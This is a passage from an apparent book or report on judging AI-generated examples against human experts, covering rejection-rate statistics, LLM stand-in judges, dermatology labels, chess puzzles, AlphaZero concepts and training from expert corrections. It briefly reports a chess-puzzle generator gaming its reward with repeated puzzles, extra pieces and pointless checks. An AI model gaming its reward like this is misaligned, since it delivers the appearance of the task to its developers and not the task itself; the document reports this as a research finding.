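In the second scenario, the intervals for generated and real cases overlap slightly, but this doesn't mean that the difference could easily be chance. The researchers need an interval for the difference itself. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of each interval in the table, with 1 for generated cases and 2 for real ones, the difference p₁ − p₂ lies between

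(p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

and

(p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

In the second scenario, the difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from 0.7 to 15.5, which barely excludes zero. If the geriatricians had rejected 2 real cases instead of 1, the interval would have included zero.

In the first scenario, the difference is 0, with an interval from −12.4 to 8.3 points. The geriatricians could therefore tend to reject generated cases up to about 8 points more often than real ones without this review revealing it. With 200 real cases and the same rejection rates, the interval would shrink to about 6.5 points either way.

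Even when experts reject generated and real cases at the same rate, their reasons can reveal a mismatch. Suppose they rejected 24 generated cases, 18 of them because the confusion came on too slowly, and rejected no real case for that reason. If those 18 rejections were spread at random among all 250 cases, the chance that they would all fall on generated cases would be about 1.5%. Because the researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, they should check it on a new batch.

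If the geriatricians reject nothing, the true rejection rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of no rejections in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 50 cases, the rate could be as high as about 6%, and with 200, about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases.

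This limit applies to how often reviewers reject cases, and reviewers may miss some bad ones. If they catch only half, up to 3% of the generated cases could be bad even after 200 approvals. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the model wrote the 200 cases in 20 conversations of ten, the cases in each conversation probably resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent cases would.

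### Specialists, concept owners and crowd workers

For some concepts, the best reviewer is the person who decides what the concept is for. Stretcu and colleagues had 14 volunteers each build an image classifier for one concept, such as "gourmet tuna" or "stop sign", and let them interpret the concept as they liked. The volunteer working on "stop sign" was thinking of self-driving cars and excluded pictures of signs on posters.

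The researchers then compared classifiers trained on 600 labels from the owner with others trained on 600 or 3,000 labels from crowd workers. The crowd had good instructions, written by the owners and covering difficult cases. Three workers judged each image, and the majority vote set its label. For the seven concepts on which an untrained classifier performed worst, 600 labels from the owner produced better classifiers on average than 3,000 from the crowd. For some easier concepts, such as hair colouring, the 3,000 crowd labels produced better classifiers.

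The owners also labelled the test images, so they were right by definition. The study therefore shows only that written instructions didn't fully convey what the owners meant, not that owners have better judgement than crowd workers. This is a good reason for the geriatricians to judge the cases themselves instead of writing instructions for someone else.

Kumar and colleagues compared experts with crowd workers on 21 questions about the supportive conversations. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, but 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The crowd workers had an hour of training for one set of conversations,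 but their ratings were still less reliable than the experts'.

But on the six questions that recipients of the support also rated, the crowd agreed with the recipients more than the experts did (0.33 compared with 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that this is because the crowd and the recipients both gave generous ratings. Still, if the concept is "makes the recipient feel understood", there is a good case for including recipients among the reviewers.

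Crowd workers can still help, for example by removing garbled cases or labelling clear ones. When Stretcu and colleagues added 500 crowd labels to the owner's 600, the classifiers improved further.

### Letting a language model stand in

Early language models were poor judges of fiction. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answer the same 14 questions as the writing experts, the models agreed with the experts' majority verdict about as often as expected by chance (average kappa between −0.01 and 0.04).

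Later models have done much better on other tasks. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median weighted kappa of 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. The model also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other.

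Drucker and Mahowald compared Claude Opus 4.5's judgments of 60 counterexamples to definitions with their own and those of three philosophy graduate students. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 between the model and each person, so the model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.42. Its ratings of how important each counterexample was correlated at 0.59 with the human consensus.

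The model accepted 60% of the counterexamples, while the people accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where the model and a person disagreed, the model accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. A hospital that relied on such a model to judge generated cases could greatly underestimate how many its experts would reject. The model had also written the counterexamples, and a model may accept its own mistakes.

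Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test of whether a model can replace a human judge. It takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in the same spirit as kappa. The model passes if

R_mixed > R_human − 0.1 × (1 − R_human)

R_human is the agreement among the three people, and R_mixed is the agreement after the replacement. If R_human is 0.60, R_mixed must be above 0.56. The test checks this condition on many random resamples of the data, and it must hold in about 95% of them.

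The researchers recommend using about 100 items and requiring human agreement of at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when people barely agree. By this standard, the 60 counterexamples were too few to justify replacing the philosophers.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the model passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 47%, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The results depended heavily on the task. Every model tested on a set of restaurant reviews passed. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but replacing one person with a model reduced it to 0.61 at best. High agreement among experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will agree with them.

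A model can also pass overall but fail on part of the concept. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, used an earlier version of the test on five features of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on the five features combined. In separate tests of each feature, all the models passed on colour but did poorly on features of shape, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatology review would need a separate test for each feature.

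### Calibrating the stand-in

Using another model in place of experts is defensible for extending a review that experts have already done, such as checking 5,000 more cases or a new version of the model under review. It is much less defensible for the first review, when nobody knows which mistakes to expect. The substitute should be a different model from the one under review, preferably from another developer, although different models can still share a misconception.

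To correct for leniency, experts and the stand-in judge the same random sample. Let a be the share of expert-accepted cases that the stand-in accepts, and b the share of expert-rejected cases that it accepts. If it accepts a share q of the new cases, the share that experts would accept is approximately

t = (q − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the geriatricians accept 80 of 100 sampled cases and reject 20. The stand-in accepts 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.40. If it then accepts 84% of the 5,000 new cases, the estimated share that the geriatricians would accept is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%.

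This estimate is imprecise because b is based on only 20 cases. The 95% interval for 8 out of 20 runs from 22% to 61%, and that uncertainty alone would put t anywhere from 67% to 85%. The geriatricians should judge extra cases until they have rejected many more than 20.

The error rates used for the correction also have to come from the same kind of cases as those being corrected. In the counterexample study, the published counts imply that the model accepted about 88% of the early-round counterexamples that a person accepted and 47% of those that a person rejected. Across all ten rounds, the model accepted only 36% of counterexamples, so the formula estimates that a person would accept −27%, which is impossible. The model must have been stricter with the later counterexamples, so its error rates on the early ones can't be used to correct the total.

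The hospital should therefore recalibrate whenever the prompt, the model under review or the stand-in changes. The geriatricians should also keep judging a random sample from every batch, including cases the stand-in accepted.

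## Who is right when the expert and the model disagree?

Who is right depends on why the expert and the model disagree and on what makes a judgment correct. A biopsy can show that a dermatologist was wrong about a mole, but no comparable test can show that poets are wrong about what counts as a haiku.

### Finding out why an expert rejected an example

Suppose a generator alters a photograph of a mole until a classifier labels it melanoma, and a dermatologist thinks the result looks nothing like melanoma. The classifier may have a different concept, but researchers should test other explanations too:

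| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The model's concept differs | Change only the disputed detail in real examples. The model's verdict changes and the experts' verdict doesn't, or the reverse. |
| The generator added something the model doesn't use | Make the same change. The model's verdict stays the same. |
| The feature's label is wrong | Hide the label and have experts describe what the activating examples share. Their description predicts the feature's response to new inputs better than the label did. |
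| The written definition is unclear | Ask reviewers which part of the definition they applied, then rewrite it. A new group of reviewers disagrees less. |
| The reviewer made a mistake | Show the reviewer the same example weeks later. The verdict changes. |
| Experts hold different concepts | Repeat the review with a clear definition. Each expert's verdicts are stable, but they differ from the other experts' verdicts. |

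More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Checking for mistakes and unclear definitions first makes sense because those tests need only the reviewers' time.

Repeated examples can also show how much disagreement random mistakes would produce. If a reviewer gives the wrong verdict with probability e each time, two verdicts on the same example will differ with probability

2e(1 − e)

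Suppose two dermatologists each change their verdict on 20% of repeated examples. Then e, the chance that a reviewer makes a random mistake on an example, is about 0.11, and if they share a concept, they should also disagree with each other on about 20% of examples. If they disagree on 35%, random mistakes can't explain the difference, and they are probably using different concepts or reading the definition differently. This test misses any mistake that a reviewer makes every time.

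Published collections also contain mistakes. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious images in six skin-image collections and had several dermatologists check them. The researchers removed the irrelevant images and near duplicates that the dermatologists confirmed, and used the dermatologists' answers to estimate how many labels were wrong.

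### When the experts disagree with each other

Specialists often disagree even about medical diagnoses. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied photographs for which several dermatologists each ranked the likely diagnoses from 419 possible conditions. For one photograph, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, but only one put it alone in first place. Four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels.

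The usual method turns such rankings into a single correct answer. A diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and the one with the most points counts as the truth. Stutz and colleagues treated the result as uncertain instead. They converted the points into shares λ̂ that add up to 1, and drew many alternative sets of shares from

λ ~ Dirichlet(γλ̂)

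A Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of shares that add up to 1. The number γ represents how much the researchers trust the dermatologists, and a larger γ keeps these sets closer to λ̂. Nobody knows the right value of γ, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a range of values.

For the photograph described above, the leading diagnosis was haemangioma in some draws and melanoma in others. The first classifier's top three diagnoses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and the second's included both. If haemangioma were the only correct answer, both classifiers would be right. But the first classifier's list contained the leading diagnosis in 52% of the draws, while the second's contained it in 99%.

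Using this method and a second statistical model, Stutz and colleagues found significant uncertainty about the leading diagnosis in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which draw counted as the truth, and the usual method typically overestimated accuracy. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when the researchers compared each classifier's top two or three diagnoses with the experts' top two or three, instead of checking only for the experts' leading diagnosis.

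Two dermatologists looked at some of the most uncertain cases and attributed only a few of the disagreements to mistakes or poor labelling. In most cases, they thought the photographs and patient details didn't contain enough information. More reviewers would not solve that problem. In the collection used by *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three dermatologists reviewed 716 cases, and all three considered the photographs good enough to assess in only 318 of them.

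Accounting for uncertainty can also reverse a comparison between language models. Suppose three geriatricians review 200 delirium cases from each of two models. They unanimously reject 20 of model A's cases, reject 24 of model B's by two votes to one, and unanimously accept the rest. By majority vote, model B is worse, with 24 rejected cases to model A's 20. If each case is instead weighted by the fraction of geriatricians who rejected it, model A is worse, with a total of 20 to model B's 16.

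Now suppose we want to know how many cases most geriatricians would reject. If we assume that every rejection rate was equally likely before the vote, the probability that most geriatricians would reject a case is 15/16 after three votes to reject, 11/16 after two and 1/16 after none. The expected number of such cases is

First model: 20 × 15/16 + 180 × 1/16 = 30

Second model: 24 × 11/16 + 176 × 1/16 = 27.5

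The first model now looks slightly worse. The totals depend on the starting assumption, but a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence of a bad case than a unanimous one.

A model's score is also hard to interpret when experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the correct answer is very uncertain, an expert may do no better than someone answering at random. If a share p of experts would answer yes to a question, a new expert will agree with the majority with probability max(p, 1 − p). That probability is 95% if experts split 95 to 5, but only 55% if they split 55 to 45, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A model that agrees with the majority on 55% of such closely split questions has therefore done as well as another expert would.

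Researchers should report results separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree, and measure how well an expert does on the same test. For example, with three dermatologists, they can compare both the model's answers and one dermatologist's answers with those of the other two.

Treating a vote as the truth can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) examines a method that gives a set of possible skin diagnoses, sized to contain the correct one 72% of the time. When researchers sized the sets using voted labels, the sets fell short of that target by 10% on average, measured against the experts' own annotations.

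### What makes an answer correct

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) warn against treating expert labels as objective when the underlying knowledge is uncertain. How much authority the labels deserve depends on the concept.

For melanoma, a biopsy is usually a better standard than a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph, although pathologists can disagree too. A generated image has no patient to biopsy, so researchers have to test the disputed sign on real patients. Suppose a classifier gives higher melanoma scores to moles when the skin grooves around them are less prominent, which was one of the signs of debatable relevance in the study of five skin classifiers. Researchers could compare moles that match on the signs dermatologists already use but differ in their grooves. If biopsies at several hospitals found more melanomas among the moles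 with less prominent grooves, the classifier would be using something that dermatologists had overlooked.

No independent test, like a biopsy in medicine, can settle whether a poem is a sonnet. If a model classifies poems as sonnets when almost all poets and critics would not, its concept of a sonnet is wrong, because their practice determines what the word means. If poets and critics are split, the model can't agree with both groups.

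People may also disagree because their values differ. Stutz and colleagues note that annotators disagree widely about which online comments are toxic. A majority vote on such a question may only show which side had more reviewers. Reporting each group's verdicts is more informative. Whoever is responsible for the system should then openly choose which standard it follows.

### Judging creative chess puzzles

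A strong chess program can usually check whether a move in a puzzle wins, but whether the puzzle is creative is a matter of taste.

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network on puzzles from the website Lichess, then rewarded it for generating positions where only one move could win and the solution was counter-intuitive. They measured counter-intuitiveness mainly by how deeply a chess program had to search before finding the solution, and tuned this measure on 84 hand-picked positions. With the reward, the share of generated positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%.

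The network also learned to earn the reward in ways that had little to do with creativity. It repeated the same puzzle, added extra pieces, and let the losing side give pointless checks, which made the position harder for the program but no more interesting. The players are right about these puzzles, because the researchers designed the reward to approximate players' judgement. The researchers added rules to discourage such tricks, but concluded that a high reward still didn't guarantee a creative puzzle.

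Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.74 |
| Generated, hand-picked for a booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Generated, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 2.53 |

The booklet scored only 0.09 higher than the books on creativity, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39, so the difference could easily be chance. Its lead in fun is more convincing. But experienced players had picked the booklet puzzles from many candidates, so these ratings partly reflect the players' taste. The automatically selected puzzles are a better guide to the network's own concept, and they scored below the books on creativity, fun and realism.

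The researchers also sent the booklet to three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that the three rarely chose the same favourites. All three praised one puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks to be captured and then quietly moves the queen to a far corner. Each of the other eight highlighted puzzles was chosen by only one of them.

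The experts' reasons suggest they applied different standards. Sadler likes positions that could arise from sensible play and loses interest if one side's pieces are clearly misplaced. Avni looks for a surprising first move and a puzzle that is challenging but not frustrating. Levitt commented on paradox, geometry, flow and depth. However, the experts were choosing favourites rather than judging every puzzle. They may have considered a puzzle creative without highlighting it, so their choices don't measure how often they disagreed.

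The reviewers also found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional compositions. Objections like these are more useful to the developers than the reviewers' favourite picks, because they show what the reward left out.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

When a model is much better than people at a task, its unfamiliar concepts may be worth learning. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people don't have and teach them to grandmasters.

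They selected the concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training.
2. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t. Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations in the better and worse sequences.
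3. They found other positions that fit the same direction and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had rarely chosen the same moves. They looked for concepts that this student could apply to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

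About 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The last step shows that a concept is less typical of human games, but not that people don't know it, since grandmasters may understand an idea they rarely play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for the same puzzles, without names or descriptions of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

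| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls imply at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

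A more serious problem is that the study reports no control group for the grandmasters. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. They did use a control for the student networks. They trained some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks learned less. A similar control group of grandmasters would have shown whether the choice of examples mattered for people too.

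One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still have the better position, whereas without the advance White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying it and 2 of 4 afterward. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

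### New words for machine concepts

People can learn a concept from examples even when nobody can describe it, but discussing it through examples is slow. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. In chess, "fork" and "pin" let players discuss complicated positions briefly, and a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts might do the same.

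A new word may also discourage people from assuming that a model shares their concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest a name such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the model's concept may have different boundaries from human sentiment.

The researchers also tested a way to add new words to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each new word, they trained only its embedding, using examples of preferred responses. People could then use the word in ordinary prompts. The researchers made words for human ideas of length and diversity, and another for what the model treats as a good response.

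One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues concede this may be possible, but argue that long descriptions are hard to combine and reuse. I think the bigger risk is that a name, like a feature label, makes a concept seem better understood than it is.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes later experiments in which models explained the new words themselves. In one, researchers trained a word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of "single". When they asked the model questions such as what kinds of responses the word describes, its answers conveyed that the responses would be incorrect. Not every question worked for every word, so the researchers had another model, Gemini, summarise the answers. Learned words also worked better than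 examples in a prompt for combining several concepts, for example to get short responses that contain numbers.

The researchers already knew what these words should mean, so they could tell whether an explanation was right. For a concept nobody understands, they would need another test, such as replacing the word in a prompt with the model's explanation and checking whether the responses stay the same. Experts could also use the explanation to sort new examples, including some that fall just outside the concept.

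### Is an unfamiliar concept knowledge or a shortcut?

A concept that experts don't recognise may be a discovery, but it may also be a rule that works only in familiar conditions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers might contain better ideas than people have, but the network plays much worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so it probably relies partly on patterns that occur only in ordinary games.

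A model's concept may be a shortcut even if the model can teach it to another network. A classifier that reports a hummingbird whenever it sees a bird feeder could teach this rule to another classifier, and the student would do well on new photographs labelled by its teacher. People could learn the rule too. Testing for a shortcut requires correct answers that don't come from the model, and examples from conditions where the shortcut would fail.

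AlphaZero's judgment has stronger support than most models' because it wins games, but its wins don't show that each extracted concept contributes to its success. Researchers could test a disagreement by having a different chess program play out the puzzle position many times from AlphaZero's move and many times from the grandmaster's. They could repeat the test with human players. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people can take advantage of an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. The grandmaster's move could therefore be better against a person even if AlphaZero's is better against a computer.

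## How can disagreement be turned into training signal?

Developers can use experts' disagreements with a model to train it in four ways. They can retrain it on the experts' verdicts, have it learn from their corrections, train it to predict how often they will accept an example, or rearrange its internal representations to match what people consider similar. All four assume that the model is what needs to change, which isn't always true.

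### Deciding what to change

Suppose geriatricians reject a batch of generated delirium cases because the written definition didn't say how recently the confusion must have begun. Training on those verdicts would teach the model an arbitrary reading of a vague sentence. The tests for finding out why an expert and a model disagree also show what to correct:

| What the tests showed | What to change |
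|---|---|
| The written definition was unclear | The definition, after which reviewers judge the affected cases again |
| The reviewer made a mistake | That verdict |
| A feature's label was wrong | The label |
| The image generator added something the classifier ignores | The generator |
| A biopsy or similar test supported the model | The training label, and perhaps the experts' criteria |
| Experts hold different concepts | The training target, which can keep the split vote or follow a standard that someone openly chooses |
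| The model's concept differs from the accepted standard | The model |

Skipping this step can make the model worse. In the earlier example, a single geriatrician rejected 16 bad cases and 18 good ones. A model trained on all 34 rejections would mostly learn to avoid good cases.

### Labelling behaviour that hasn't happened

Many labels teach a model nothing new because it already handles those examples correctly. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that constructs the examples most worth asking about. ReQueST trains a reward model, a network that predicts how good or bad a person would consider an action. The reward model then guides an agent, such as a program that drives a simulated car.

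1. An agent moves at random through a training environment, and a generative model learns from the recordings what plausible sequences of events look like.
2. Several copies of the reward model learn from a few labelled demonstrations to classify each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The algorithm constructs a new sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ).
4. A person labels each step of the sequence, the reward models train on the labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

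Here p(τ) is the sequence's plausibility under the generative model, and λ sets how much plausibility counts. J(τ) takes four forms in turn: the predicted reward, its negative, the disagreement between the copies of the reward model, and the distance from sequences the person has already labelled.

Disagreement between copies is different from each copy's own uncertainty. If two of the four copies give a step a 90% chance of being good and the other two give it 10%, the copies have learned different rules, and a label will show which is right. If all four give it 50%, the disagreement is zero, and the step may be one that people also find borderline.

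Like an optimised image, the sequences with the highest predicted reward show a person what the reward model treats as ideal. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The demonstrations started at the lower left and ended at the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted an even higher reward for continuing up and to the right past the goal. The first highest-reward examples were in the upper right corner, and correctly labelling them "neutral" fixed the mistake before any agent acted on it.

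In the final test, the agent started in the upper right, close to the trap. The reward model trained with ReQueST identified all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which were limited to feedback on places the agent had visited in training, identified none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The researchers designed this task so that the comparison methods would rarely come across the trap. When training and testing started from the same place, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse. Simulated users supplied all the labels. Real people might struggle to label the constructed sequences, which in the car-racing task were incomprehensible until the researchers made them start from real situations and follow the car's predicted motion. ReQueST also depends on a good generative model, which is hard to train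 for complicated environments.

Later studies apply the idea to the reward models that developers use to train language models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a system to find texts that fool a reward model and adds them to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model harder to exploit and improved the language models trained with it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Although the strongest version of its training made the reward model slightly worse on ordinary validation data, language models trained with that reward model were better than those trained with the original. But a language model judged which outputs were better, so the result doesn't show that experts would agree.

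### Correcting counterfactual images

Counterfactual images can expose a classifier's shortcut and help remove it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a method for this, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Both titles refer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

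A generator alters each training image so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two images and decides whether the alteration changed what really defines the class. If it did, the algorithm discards the altered image; otherwise, it adds the image to the training data with the original image's label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

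One of their tests used images of ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop. The classifier had to distinguish "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones, which have more layers of surrounding cells and are usually larger. In 1,235 of the 1,507 images, the follicle was either small and primordial or large and growing, so a classifier that looked only at size would be right 82% of the time. Suppose the generator changes the classifier's verdict from "primordial" to "growing" just by enlarging the follicle. A biologist would say that it is still primordial, and the classifier would gain an example of a large primordial follicle, which was rare in the original data.

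Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for large and small follicles of each type and averaged the four results, so a classifier that used only size would score 50%. Their method raised the score from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best alternative. On slides of possible cancer tissue, one alternative did slightly better (81.3% against 78.7%), although the researchers had given it information about which images contained the shortcut.

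The method depends heavily on the image generator, because the teacher has nothing useful to correct if the generator can't produce the relevant change. On the cancer slides, the original classifier scored 55.3%. When the researchers replaced their generator with each of three older ones, the score stayed the same with one and fell with the other two.

The teacher in most of the experiments was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A hospital that already had such a network could use it as its classifier. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on artificial images of squares. The person's feedback helped, though less than the second network's. With random feedback, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the content of the feedback and not just from having more images.

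Judging thousands of image pairs would take an expert a long time. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) generates the images faster, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reduces the number of judgments needed. The second method groups the altered images by the direction of change inside the network, such as "larger" or "darker", and the teacher judges each direction once from a collage of before-and-after pairs. With 20 directions, 50 images per direction and three classifiers that share the same underlying network, the teacher makes 20 decisions instead of 3,000. But a wrong decision mislabels every image in the group, so checking a few images from each group individually would be sensible.

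Altered texts need checking too. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model made small edits to texts to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the correct label. A human reviewer looked at 100 edited texts that had passed an automatic check and found that the original label was still correct for 94. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The mistakes were subtle changes of meaning, which are easy to miss and could teach a classifier the wrong boundary.

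### Comparing a local model with a general one

In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) look for useful examples by training two models and finding where they disagree. Their method, CoDev, teaches a text classifier one rule at a time, such as "mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence negative".

The user writes a few labelled sentences that illustrate a rule, and a small local model learns the rule from those alone. The general model learns from all the data, including its original training data. The language model GPT-3 then writes new sentences similar to those on which the two models disagree most. The user discards any that the rule doesn't cover and labels the rest. Each label corrects at least one of the models, and the process stops when new sentences no longer produce disagreements.

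In one experiment, the researchers started with ten misleading product reviews. All the reviews that mentioned "battery life" were positive, and all those that mentioned "my skin" were negative. They then added 50 labelled reviews, either from the same misleading sample or with CoDev:

| Training | Accuracy on misleading reviews | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.7% | 82.6% |
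| More reviews from the misleading sample | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

A test on reviews like those in the misleading sample would have ranked the worst classifier first. The experiment used an automatic classifier in place of the user, so it shows the value of choosing examples well but doesn't test how well people can label them.

Teaching a model one rule can damage another. The researchers looked at sentences on which a model changed its answer after learning a second, potentially conflicting rule. With CoDev's data, 7 of 50 answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right. With data from an earlier tool, 24 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. CoDev keeps the local model for each old rule and compares it with the general model again whenever a user adds a new rule.

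The method can miss a mistake that both models make, because the models then agree. CoDev reduces this risk by sometimes asking users about sentences on which the models agree. In a pilot study, all four participants eventually reached sentences they couldn't label. One participant, who was defining toxic comments about gender, ended up with sentences like "Men have caused most of the wars". Forcing a yes or no at that point would add an arbitrary boundary to the training data. CoDev also can't settle cases where two users want different labels for the same sentence.

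### Learning from corrections

A correction contains more information than a rejection because it shows what the expert would have accepted. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had edited, with quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions.

The researchers turned each pair of paragraphs into four training examples. In two of them, the model had to choose the better paragraph, once in each order so that it couldn't learn to prefer whichever came first. In the other two, it had to give each paragraph's score. The researchers trained a fairly small language model on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections.

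It chose the better text 74.3% of the time, while o3 reached 64.3% and GPT-4o only 40.9%. But 74.3% is the average of five very different results:

| What the model compared | Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-written paragraphs | Experts | 99.8% |
| Long stories by people and models | Experts | 80.6% |
| AI-written paragraphs and their edited versions | Experts | 72.6% |
| Paragraphs by two skilled human writers | Experts | 67.3% |
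| Answers from two chatbots | Crowd | 51.0% |

The average gives each collection equal weight. If each comparison counts equally instead, accuracy is about 70%, because the crowd's collection is the largest. The near-perfect first result may also have little to do with quality, since a commercial detector of AI-written text scored 100% on the same comparisons. In the training pairs, the better version was always the one a person had edited, so the model may partly have learned to detect signs of AI writing.

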